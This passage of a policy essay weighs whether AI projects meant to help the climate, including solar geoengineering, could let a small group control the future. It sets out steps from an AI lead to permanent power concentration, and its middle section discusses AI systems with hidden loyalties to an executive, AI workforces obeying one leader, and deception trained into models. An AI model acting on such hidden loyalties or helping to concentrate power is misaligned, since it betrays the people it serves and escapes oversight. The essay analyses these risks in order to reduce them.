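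But the critics probably exaggerate how much the mission explains. SoftBank raised $11.1 billion of high-yield debt in September 2026 to invest in OpenAI, and the lenders presumably cared more about interest payments than the mission. Companies with less ambitious missions have also raised huge sums. Some people who don't profit from AI also believe it helps the climate. Schön and colleagues, who warn that the benefits of AI are concentrated among a few actors with large resources, list international bodies and academics alongside technology companies among those who promote it as a climate tool. A goal with ugly origins may still be a good one, so the history that Gebru and Torres describe is not evidence about whether AI would help to decarbonise steel.

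The OpenAI case also counts partly against them. OpenAI had written its mission into the founding documents of a charity, so two Attorneys General could use it to block the original restructuring. They would have had far weaker grounds for acting against a conventional company with no mission. A public promise can help those who make it gain power, but outsiders can also hold them to it if it has legal force.

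### When self-interest helps everyone: solar panels

The best reply to this suspicion is that the motives may not matter, because governments and companies often produce global benefits while pursuing their own advantage. Cheap solar panels are an example. China's government treated solar manufacturing as a strategic industry. According to the IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022), China had invested more than $50 billion in new production capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and its share of every stage of manufacturing exceeded 80%. The agency credits Chinese industrial policy with helping to cut the cost of panels by more than 80%.

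China wanted exports, jobs and a strong position in a growing industry, and in pursuing them it gave the rest of the world some of the cheapest electricity in history. The climate would be in a worse state if China had waited to act until its motives were unselfish. An advocate of AI can fairly argue that a project driven by Microsoft's profits or American dominance could also benefit the rest of the world, and ask why anyone should object to its selfish motives if it produces cheap fusion.

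The example works because of several features of solar panels. China's manufacturers profited by selling as many as possible, which also helped the climate. They competed fiercely, so most of the savings went to buyers. The seller also gives up control of a panel once it is sold, so a panel on a roof in Pakistan keeps producing electricity for decades, even if its owner quarrels with the Chinese government.

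Even here, the reply has limits. China kept the factories, and in December 2022 its government proposed restricting exports of technology for making solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon inside a panel. It was happy to let other countries have panels but less willing to let them learn how to make them. Inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, have also raised concern. A panel gives its maker no continuing control, but an inverter might, because many inverters communicate over the internet. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made inverters after experts found undocumented communication equipment in some of them.

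Some products of advanced AI would resemble the panel. If a company's AI designed a better battery and the company sold it everywhere, or published how to make it, customers would benefit whatever the company hoped to gain. A downloaded open-weight model also keeps working without its developer's permission. In these cases the reply holds, and someone judging the project need not care much about its motives as long as there are rival suppliers.

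Relying on sales to spread the benefits fails when the owner gains more by withholding a benefit than by selling it. A government might keep a fusion design secret for its navy, or offer it only to allies. It also fails when users need continuing access. A country that ran its electricity grid through another country's AI could lose the service if that country's government ordered its companies to cut it off. Sales also don't help with tasks that earn little money, such as removing carbon for everyone's benefit, unless a government pays for them.

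An advocate who relies on the solar example should therefore explain what the project will hand over, and whether recipients can keep using it against the owner's wishes. That may be simple to answer for a battery design, but it is much harder for superintelligence, because the owner would presumably keep the system and distribute only some of what it produced. China needed customers for its solar panels, and they could buy elsewhere or do without. But an owner whose AI was far enough ahead to dominate its rivals might not need customers.

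## How control of the project could become control of the future

An organisation that runs a successful AI project controls some software, a staff and perhaps a few data centres. It does not control an army, a court or another country. Before control of the project could become control of the future, five things would have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. One project gets ahead of the others.
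2. Its AI takes over AI research, which widens the lead.
3. The lead gives the owner military or economic dominance.
4. The people who could stop the owner lose the power to do so.
5. The arrangement becomes permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine chains of this kind and warn that evidence for one step does not support the whole sequence. Someone who thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened should give the full chain a 33% chance. At 50% per step, the chance is 3%. Some routes are shorter, though. For example, a president who already commands an army needs less of a technical lead than a company does.

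### How large the leads are now

Nobody could dominate the world with an AI only slightly better than everyone else's, and the leads that outsiders can measure are small. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the first publicly available proprietary models to match their scores on an index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

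The gap has not been growing steadily either. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. If one company's AI were already helping it pull ahead of everyone else, the gap should have widened.

However, they cover only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but did not release it until June. The Anthropic model that found the 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026 was also internal. If private models are another three months ahead, the real gap between the best laboratory and the best downloadable model is about six months. A downloaded model also needs chips to run on. A university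 with the same model as a frontier developer might run a few hundred copies, while the developer runs millions.

Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that each year the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed for any given level of performance falls by two-thirds. If both trends continue for two years, the newest model will cost about six times as much to develop, and matching today's best model will take a ninth of the computing power it takes now. Fewer organisations could then afford to develop the most advanced models, but many could follow a year or two behind.

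They expect the number of frontier projects to shrink, partly because a government might merge them for security. They also list evidence against this. Only four groups developed the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020, compared with more than twenty since then. In April 2025 they thought the reasons to expect more developers were weaker overall than the reasons to expect fewer. Twenty months later, the reasons to expect more look stronger, with a Chinese open-weight model three months behind the best public one.

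### When AI does the research

A three-month lead means little at today's speed, but it would matter much more if AI improved AI and each improved version then worked faster on the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can replace human researchers, research should speed up enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its reasoning is that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because people are slow to train and limited in number, while the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the total humans can do.

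This could happen suddenly. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is about the difference between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first ChatGPT.

Suppose this happens to a leader and then, three months later, to its closest rival, and that progress afterwards returns to its old pace. The leader's initial three-month lead grows by the end of the third month to 27 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival's acceleration then begins, and by the end of the seventh month the gap is back to three months. The leader would have a very large advantage, but only for a short time, unless it used that time to stop the rival or to gain something that lasts. It could buy up chips, sabotage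 competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. A rival that started six months behind would be in a worse position, because the leader's acceleration would end before the rival's began.

This link could break in several ways. AI research might depend on experiments that take a fixed amount of time and computing power, no matter how clever the researcher is. Spies or departing employees might take the new methods to rivals. Even the forecast that Davidson and colleagues cite leaves a 60% chance that software does not produce such a jump.

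### From better AI to dominance

Davidson and colleagues list four ways a major power with superintelligence might come to dominate the others. It could prevent them from developing their own powerful AI, invent weapons that change the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did, grow faster than the rest of the world, or eventually capture most of the solar energy available in space.

Existing nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the military routes. A country with much worse AI can still threaten unbearable retaliation, so the leader would have to neutralise that threat. In November 2026, *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, introduced a podcast on whether the United States could break nuclear deterrence by dominating space. The country could soon have around 99% of the world's space launch capacity. One guest, Avi Parrack,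 expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. Rivals could also resist, for instance by jamming satellites or striking launch sites.

Even if an AI designed new weapons quickly, someone would still have to build and test them, and rivals would probably notice. Military dominance therefore seems likely to come more slowly than a lead in software, unless the AI's owner can take over weapons that others have already built.

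The economic route to control requires no fighting. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to "achieve complete world domination", and his definition does not mention weapons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

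The mathematics is simple. If a country starts with a share *s* of world output and grows faster than everyone else by a steady margin *d*, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's after *t* years is:

*s*/(1 − *s*) × e^(*dt*)

According to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), no country today earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. The table uses these figures as starting points.

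| Growth advantage over the rest of the world | Country starting at 25%: years to half of world output | Years to 99% | Company starting at 1%: years to half of world output | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 55 | 285 | 230 | 460 |
| 10 points a year | 11 | 57 | 46 | 92 |
| 30 points a year | 4 | 19 | 15 | 31 |

At ordinary growth rates, no country outgrows the rest of the world within a human lifetime. With the explosive growth that some researchers expect from AI, a country could do it in two decades, but only if its advantage lasted that long. Trade would work against this, because a country that sells its inventions makes its customers richer too, as cheap Chinese solar panels did. Other governments could also copy the technology, cut off supplies or even attack, though Forethought explicitly sets aside whether they would attack. Forethought describes the whole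 argument as speculative and its conclusions as tentative.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dominance over other countries does not by itself put a few people in charge. The leading country might still have elections, courts and an army that obeys the law. The fourth link requires these checks to fail.

Checks on power have so far depended on the fact that nobody can rule alone. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce goods and income to tax. All of them can refuse, and sometimes they do. In 1973, the American attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried it out, but the public outrage helped to end Nixon's presidency. Large undertakings need even more cooperation. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed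 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants that many people to help has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable.

AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors that would follow.

**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** A president might replace soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that put the president's orders first. This could happen without an apparent plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority if the two conflict. The gap matters only if the head of state gives an illegal order. The right behaviour is also hard to specify in advance, for example in a constitutional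 crisis where the court and the president each claim that the law is on their side.

An AI could have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve the organization that uses it while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. If AI systems do most of the development work, one disloyal generation could build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached systems that a government or an army relied on. They acknowledge that the deception researchers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, but they worry that outside inspectors might have much weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

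**Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** A few people might have AI that plans, persuades, hacks or designs weapons far better than anything available to others. Companies already keep some models to themselves, and there are good safety reasons not to sell the most dangerous abilities to the public. But the same restrictions may not apply to a chief executive or a head of state. Once AI systems have replaced the engineers, few colleagues may be left who know how the leader is using the system.

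These risks reinforce each other. A leader with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to the leader into the army. The danger exists even if the leader didn't plan a coup from the start. In the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, people first seek more moderate power, and some may believe that a catastrophe will follow if they don't take charge.

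Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, which is strong evidence that the present checks work. It is weaker evidence about a world without human soldiers, because one of the main reasons coups fail is that soldiers refuse to take part. The first two risk factors are dangerous only if governments and armies also use AI widely, so a country that kept people in government and military roles, or bought its AI systems from several independent suppliers, would be much harder to take over. Exclusive access is dangerous even if governments and armies don't use AI widely.

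### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could also lose power while every institution stayed in place. Hadshar points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Elections would continue, but a vote every four or five years might have little effect when the economy changes completely in between. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an America where a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investments and influence what people believe. Voters choose whoever offers them the best material benefits and are happy because they are getting rich.

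A company could gain control of the future lawfully. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how plausible it is, that an AI company with a monopoly might grow faster than its own country's economy until it owned nearly everything in the country. It would have bought its position through a series of transactions, none of which was a seizure of power on its own.

People might also lose the ability to notice what is happening, especially if they rely on AI systems owned by the companies involved for news and advice. Hadshar calls this epistemic interference. The experts she spoke to disagree about whether it matters more than deliberate power grabs or the concentration of wealth.

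Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to restore their influence, and they stress that handing tasks to machines does not prove this has happened. Voters who can still tax a company, break it up or switch suppliers have a way to restore theirs. A gradual loss of influence also leaves people more time to object than a coup does, and good AI could help them use that time. Hadshar suggests that it might make government more transparent and direct democracy easier. But a gradual change has no obvious moment to object, and the people who could reverse it may be benefiting from it.

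### Making the arrangement permanent

Earlier tyrannies ended in ways that AI could prevent. Rulers died and their successors had different ideas, officials changed sides, or an invading army overthrew the regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cited by Davidson and colleagues, argue that AGI would make lock-in technically possible because its owner could build systems that preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Such a system doesn't age, and its owner can keep copies in many places.

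Control of one country would not be enough to control the future, since other countries could still intervene. The group would have to dominate the whole world or sign treaties that permanently forbid outside interference. Hadshar likewise says that a group that seized one institution might still be far from making all the important decisions. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts power concentration as extreme only if disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so a brief dictatorship would not qualify.

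This last link has the least evidence, because nobody has built a system that deliberately preserved anything for a thousand years. The ruling group might quarrel, the AI might drift from its instructions, or the instructions might prove ambiguous in circumstances nobody imagined. Any of these could end the arrangement, but even if it lasted only two centuries, it would feel permanent to everyone who lived under it.

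### Torges's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, November 2026) estimates the probabilities of different routes by which a small group could take control. Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it, even if it sets the AI's goals and then steps back. The estimate excludes the gradual loss of influence, which would add to the total for anyone who considers it a serious possibility.

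Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which one estimate puts at 2 to 10%, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

Torges gives each route a range and adds up the midpoints. The autocracy route contributes 6 points, about a quarter of the total. Using the bottom or top of that route's range instead would make the total 19% or 27%. He says the total could reasonably be a few points lower, and that it might reach about 25% if less likely routes were included, such as a seizure of power by military officers.

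One figure affects almost everything else. Torges gives a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, and he uses this in every route except a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, who could divide the world between them without any one country dominating. If the other routes are proportional to that figure, halving it to 35% halves their contributions. Let *d* be the number of percentage points that come from the deal. The new total is then:

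*d* + (23 − *d*)/2 = 11.5 + *d*/2

If the deal accounts for 2 of the 23 points, for example, the total falls to 12.5%. Someone who thinks that nuclear weapons, trade and spying will prevent any country from dominating the rest should therefore cut their estimate by about half or more.

The 70% also shows how much the estimate depends on politics within the leading country. If almost all of the 23% depends on a country gaining dominance, then Torges is assuming a roughly one-in-three chance that, in that case, a small group controls the dominant country. Readers may find that chance easier to judge.

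Torges makes clear that these are personal judgements. He combined his gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. There are no past superintelligences to check them against, and he writes for an organisation that specialises in such dangers, whose researchers may well see more of them than other people do. The 23% also assumes that aligned superintelligence arrives this century, so a reader who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that would put the danger at about 11.5%. The 23% does fit the earlier calculation for an early launch, which also covers what happens after a success, although it applies to any superintelligence this century and not to a particular project launched today.

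### What a panel of 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks from AI over the following five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The centralisation of power was among the five risks they rated most severe. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps against it.

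The panel's estimate and Torges's measure different things, although the panel's looks far more alarming because it covers only five years. The panel counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion of damage, or did intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is a quarter of what the largest technology firms spent in 2025. A corrupt monopoly could do that much damage without anyone ruling the world, and the damage would not have to be permanent to count.

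The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. This may mean that the next five years will be extremely dangerous, that the threshold for catastrophe is easy to reach, or that people are reluctant to write down very small probabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, and it shows that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the few researchers who specialise in it. The same panel put environmental harm from AI above 10%, even with mitigations, which complicates the case for presenting AI mainly as a remedy for climate change.

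### Whether governments and rivals would step in

The most obvious objection to the whole chain is that powerful people would try to stop it. A government can tax, sue or nationalise a company, or send soldiers to its data centres, and a company with no army would find this hard to resist. California and Delaware made OpenAI change its plans using only charity law. Hadshar adds that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, because they could lose out to a rival.

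Whether governments are willing to supervise AI companies is less certain. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen is a sharp critic of the agreement, but his description of its terms is specific. A government that chooses not to supervise companies this year could still start next year, provided it still understands what they are doing and does not depend on them too heavily.

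This objection applies to only about a third of Torges's total. Someone who finds it absurd that a chief executive could take over the world may well be right, but about 15 of the 23 points would remain. When a president and a company work together, the government that should restrain the company is part of the problem, and when an autocrat leads, no independent domestic authority exists to step in.

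Rival countries are therefore the more important check. Torges expects them to respond to an autocracy's efforts with export controls, better security, cyberattacks and more public investment. Any country could use similar measures against a leader it feared, and rivals with nuclear weapons would be very hard to ignore. But these responses are also dangerous, because a country that feels threatened may merge its AI companies into one secret project or put AI in charge of weapons before anyone has tested it properly. Competition between countries can therefore prevent one of them from dominating the world while making it easier to seize power within each of them.

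Open-weight models are a check that does not depend on anyone's political courage, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders while delaying superintelligence until 2040. They previously predicted that the present race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Under their plan, governments must work to keep leads small. The intelligence-explosion argument suggests this is right, because a three-month gap protects the public only as long as not much can happen in three months.

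### What a climate project would add

None of the five links requires anyone to care about the climate, and companies and governments would race to build advanced AI even without that motive. A climate project should therefore be blamed only for the risk it adds, not for the whole 23%. If a small group has a 23% chance of gaining control without the project and a 24% chance with it, the project adds one percentage point.

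Whether a climate project adds to the risk of its owner controlling the future depends on what the owner would gain that it could not have got otherwise. A programme of specialised models for power grids and battery materials would add almost nothing, particularly if it published the results. A large subsidy or priority access to chips for the company that is already ahead would widen its lead. Merging several laboratories into one climate project would do more, because it would remove the nearest rivals all at once.

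Climate disasters could also weaken the checks on the owner. Davidson and colleagues warn that natural disasters might lead heads of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with very little oversight. A government that declared a climate emergency might do this with the best intentions and the support of many voters. People might accept a secret government superintelligence to stop floods and famines even if they would never accept one for military power, yet the system would be just as useful for military purposes.

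A well-designed project could instead reduce the danger by helping those behind the leaders keep up. It could pay for computing power that universities and smaller countries share, or require its developers to release their models. The danger depends much more on who receives the chips, models and legal exemptions than on the contract's stated purpose.

An advocate may reply that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the climate project changes very little. If that is true, the project adds less benefit as well as less risk. Its benefit is then not everything the AI does for the climate, but only the difference the project makes, such as getting the AI built earlier or making its owner more likely to use it to cut emissions.

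## Who would control the climate remedy

Even if a climate project's AI obeys its owner perfectly and the owner uses it only to work on the climate, the owner could gain power over other countries, because some climate remedies give power to whoever runs them. A better solar cell would give its inventor a profitable business, but a system that sets the planet's temperature would give its operator influence over every country's harvests, even if human engineers had designed it without AI.

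### Four tests for a remedy

Four questions show how much power a remedy would give.

1. Can the owner keep others from using it? If so, the owner can charge for it or offer it only to friendly countries.
2. Can one party run it alone? If so, that party needs nobody's consent, even when the effects reach everyone.
3. Must it run without a break? If stopping would do serious harm, everyone depends on the operator.
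4. Can people undo it? If not, one government's decision binds all the later ones.

| Remedy | Can the owner keep others from using it? | Can one party run it alone? | Must it run without a break? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better batteries and solar cells | For a while, through patents or secrecy | Each buyer runs their own | No | Yes, buyers can replace them |
| Fusion plants | Yes, if few firms can build or repair them | A country can run its own plants once it has them | No, though the grid needs a backup | Yes, but replacing them takes years |
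| Carbon removal | The machines, but not the benefit to the climate | Yes, if it can pay | No, if the stored carbon stays put | Mostly, by emitting again |
| Solar geoengineering | The equipment, but nobody can opt out of the cooling | Yes, if it is powerful enough | Yes | Only slowly, after long use |

Batteries and solar cells give their inventor little lasting power, for the same reasons that cheap Chinese panels helped the countries that bought them. Fusion is less clear, because a country that relied on a foreign company for reactor parts could run short of electricity after a dispute. Carbon removal works slowly, and a pause only delays it.

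Solar geoengineering raises the most serious questions of control. An impatient AI owner could also use it more easily than any other remedy, because it does not require millions of people to change their cars, power plants or diets.

### How solar geoengineering cools and what it costs

Sulphur in the stratosphere can cool the Earth, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed. The volcano's sulphur dioxide formed tiny reflective droplets there. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) reports that the Earth cooled by about 0.5°C over the next year or two and then warmed again. Aircraft could copy this effect by continually releasing sulphur at high altitude to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Average temperatures could start to fall within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026). However, the carbon dioxide would stay in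 the air, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

Weitzman puts the direct cost at around $8 billion a year. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate tens of billions in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* Even $60 billion would be 1% of the $6 trillion a year that Friedman gives as the price of decarbonising, and much less than the largest technology firms spend on data centres.

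### The free driver

Efforts to cut emissions suffer from free riders. Each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Weitzman argues that geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem, which he calls the "free driver". Cooling the planet is so cheap that any country that wants more cooling can add it, and the others have to live with the result.

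In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling, *x*, and the whole world gets the same amount, *y*. A citizen's loss is:

- λ(*y* − *x*) if there is too much cooling
- (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*) if there is too little

The weight λ measures how much worse it is to overdo geoengineering than to underdo it. Weitzman suggests 3/4, which makes one degree too much cooling three times as bad as one degree too little. He assumes that countries cannot easily cancel each other's cooling, so without rules, the countries that want more keep adding it until the one with the largest *x* is satisfied, and everyone else gets too much.

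The table uses five hypothetical groups of countries with equal populations, which would prefer 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. It adds up the losses of one citizen from each group.

| Who decides | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 0°C | 0.78 |
| Any increase needs three-quarters of the votes | 0.3°C | 0.70 |
| The group that wants the most acts alone | 1.5°C | 3.30 |

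The free driver leaves the world more than four times worse off than no geoengineering at all. Weitzman proves that, in his model, a particular voting rule always selects the amount of cooling with the smallest total loss. Under this rule, increasing the cooling requires a share λ of the votes and decreasing it requires only 1 − λ, so if λ is 3/4, a quarter of the voters could order a reduction.

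He admits that this proposal is almost surely naive, and the result depends on everyone having the same λ. The politics would be harder still. If votes followed population, as he suggests, China and India together would have about 35% of the vote, enough to block any increase or force a reduction. The United States would have about 4%, and an American government seems unlikely to accept that when it could send up its own aircraft.

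### Which countries could act alone

Weitzman says that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could deploy geoengineering "if unopposed". Horton and colleagues ask what happens if other countries oppose it. They consider an extreme programme, which they do not think sensible, that would cool the Earth by 1°C by mid-century. It would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not exist today.

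They find that only ten countries have the aerospace industry to build such a fleet, and that only the United States and China could use it despite strong opposition. If India tried, for example, China could stop selling it the ingredients its drug industry depends on. A company or a billionaire might have the money, but the few firms able to build the aircraft depend on their governments and would be unlikely to defy them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) has a similar main finding, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

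This makes the free driver less of a threat than Weitzman's model suggests, but Horton and colleagues' own historical example shows that stopping one could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, but France did not announce that it would stop until 1974, and China did not stop until 1980. Eleven or seventeen years of unwanted cooling could do a lot of harm. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner also explore how private groups could cool the planet by launching many small balloons, without special aircraft.

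Horton and colleagues think nobody can predict which superpower would prevail if the two disagreed. They worry that such a dispute could add to existing tensions and help start a war. An AI lead large enough to dominate all rivals would end this balance of power, and its holder could choose the global temperature alone.

### Disputes over temperature and rain

Countries would disagree about rainfall as well as temperature. Northern farmers might welcome some warming that would be deadly in South Asia. Cooling also changes rainfall, and Lazard notes that for some regions climate models produce conflicting projections of whether rain would increase or decrease. An operator cannot avoid these disputes by cooling only its own territory, because the particles spread around the world. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* explains that injecting them at high latitudes could cool the Arctic more than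 other places, but would still affect other regions.

If the monsoon failed a year after the flights began, the affected country would probably blame the operator. The operator could reply that monsoons sometimes fail anyway, and it might be impossible for either side to prove its case. Even without proof, angry voters could push the country's government to retaliate.

### Termination shock and a second disaster

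The rapid warming of a termination shock could begin sooner than Baum assumed. He allowed five to ten years for the particles to fall, but the Climate Systems Engineering Initiative's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026) gives about two years for sulphur, which fits how quickly the cooling from Pinatubo faded. An operator that lost its aircraft would have little time to replace them.

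At the present rate, the world takes more than 40 years to warm by 1°C. If geoengineering had been offsetting that much warming and then stopped, most of it could arrive within several years. Baum points out that farmers might not know what to plant, because the right crops for each region would change too quickly.

If a nuclear war stopped the flights, Baum's double catastrophe could be especially severe. Smoke from burning cities would first cool the Earth and ruin harvests, and survivors could then face rapid heating as the smoke cleared.

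The danger grows with the length of the programme. Weitzman cites a calculation that about 70% of the peak extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air 100 years after all emissions stopped, and about 40% after 1,000 years. Baum cites a yearly chance of nuclear war of 0.1% to 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 5 to 39% during a 50-year programme and 18 to 87% during a 200-year programme. Carbon removal could shorten the programme, so anyone who proposes geoengineering as a temporary measure should explain who will pay to remove the carbon.

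Because the flights must continue, the operator could also threaten to stop them unless other countries made concessions, although stopping would hurt its own people too. Other countries could protect themselves by keeping spare aircraft ready, but then more of them could act as free drivers. Weitzman's voting rule would also need a limit on how much the cooling could fall in one year. Otherwise, a quarter of the voters could cause a termination shock by ordering a large cut all at once.

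### Private ventures and missing rules

Stardust Solutions is the best-funded company in the field. It was founded in 2023 by three Israeli physicists, two of whom had done nuclear physics for their government. In *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, Young (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million, hired a Washington lobbying firm and wants governments as customers. Its funding is about as much as the £56.8 million that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending on its entire public programme of climate-cooling research.

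Stardust says it will not deploy the technology itself. SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust* acknowledges that the company's investors will earn a return only if somebody eventually buys the technology. Stardust therefore has a reason to hope that governments choose geoengineering, even if it leaves the decision to them. It is also developing the system that would monitor the particles, so a customer might depend on Stardust to find out whether they were safe.

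Stardust was secretive for years and made scientists sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. In 2026 it revealed that its particles are amorphous silica, half a micron across, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) reports that the company aims to patent its particle. A patent would give Stardust some power over governments that came to rely on the particle, but they could always switch to sulphur, which is cheap and available everywhere.

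In April 2026, Stardust also published its own 14-page set of guidelines for such projects. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, describes them as an attempt to calm fears about commercial interests. In *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering objects that the company had already conducted outdoor activity without consulting the public. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* still lists the dates and places of any Stardust tests as undisclosed, which makes a promise of transparency harder to believe.

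Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to the public rather than waiting for government customers. Its founder, Luke Iseman, says in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". The company has 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026) in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, so it may run out of money before any regulator stops it.

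Governments have agreed on very little about solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither, Lazard reports. Hundreds of researchers have called for an end to public funding of the research, but ending only public funding would leave the research to private investors. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

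Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that Washington and Beijing have begun to treat the subject as a matter of national security. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of how negotiations over climate cooling might go. In these studies, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to matter more than the climate, and the negotiators often overlooked the scientists.

### What advanced AI would change

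Andrew Ng supports AI research on solar geoengineering. Faster and more accurate climate models would help people decide whether to use geoengineering at all, and the research gives nobody control of the temperature. But AI can remove only part of the uncertainty. Lazard explains that some of it comes from flaws in the models, which AI might correct, and some from natural chaotic variation, which no model can eliminate.

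Better forecasts could also make agreement harder. Weitzman hopes that countries will settle the voting rule early, while they do not yet know what they will want. An AI that predicted exactly how much rain each country would gain or lose would remove the uncertainty that could help them agree. But it might also show who had caused a drought, which would make it possible to compensate the victims.

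AI could make deployment cheaper by designing the missing aircraft or a better particle. More than ten countries might then be able to cool the planet. They would still have to reckon with the superpowers, but there would be more potential free drivers to watch.

The greatest change may be that countries come to depend on the AI. An operator has to decide every year how many tonnes to release and at which latitudes, and each choice favours some regions over others. If one party's AI could predict the results far better than anyone else's, other countries would have to accept or reject its recommendations without being able to check them. The owner could instruct the AI to protect the owner's farmland first, and outsiders might never notice. A formal vote on the temperature would not solve this if all the voters relied on the same model to predict the effects of each option.

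### The lesser evil and the lack of consent

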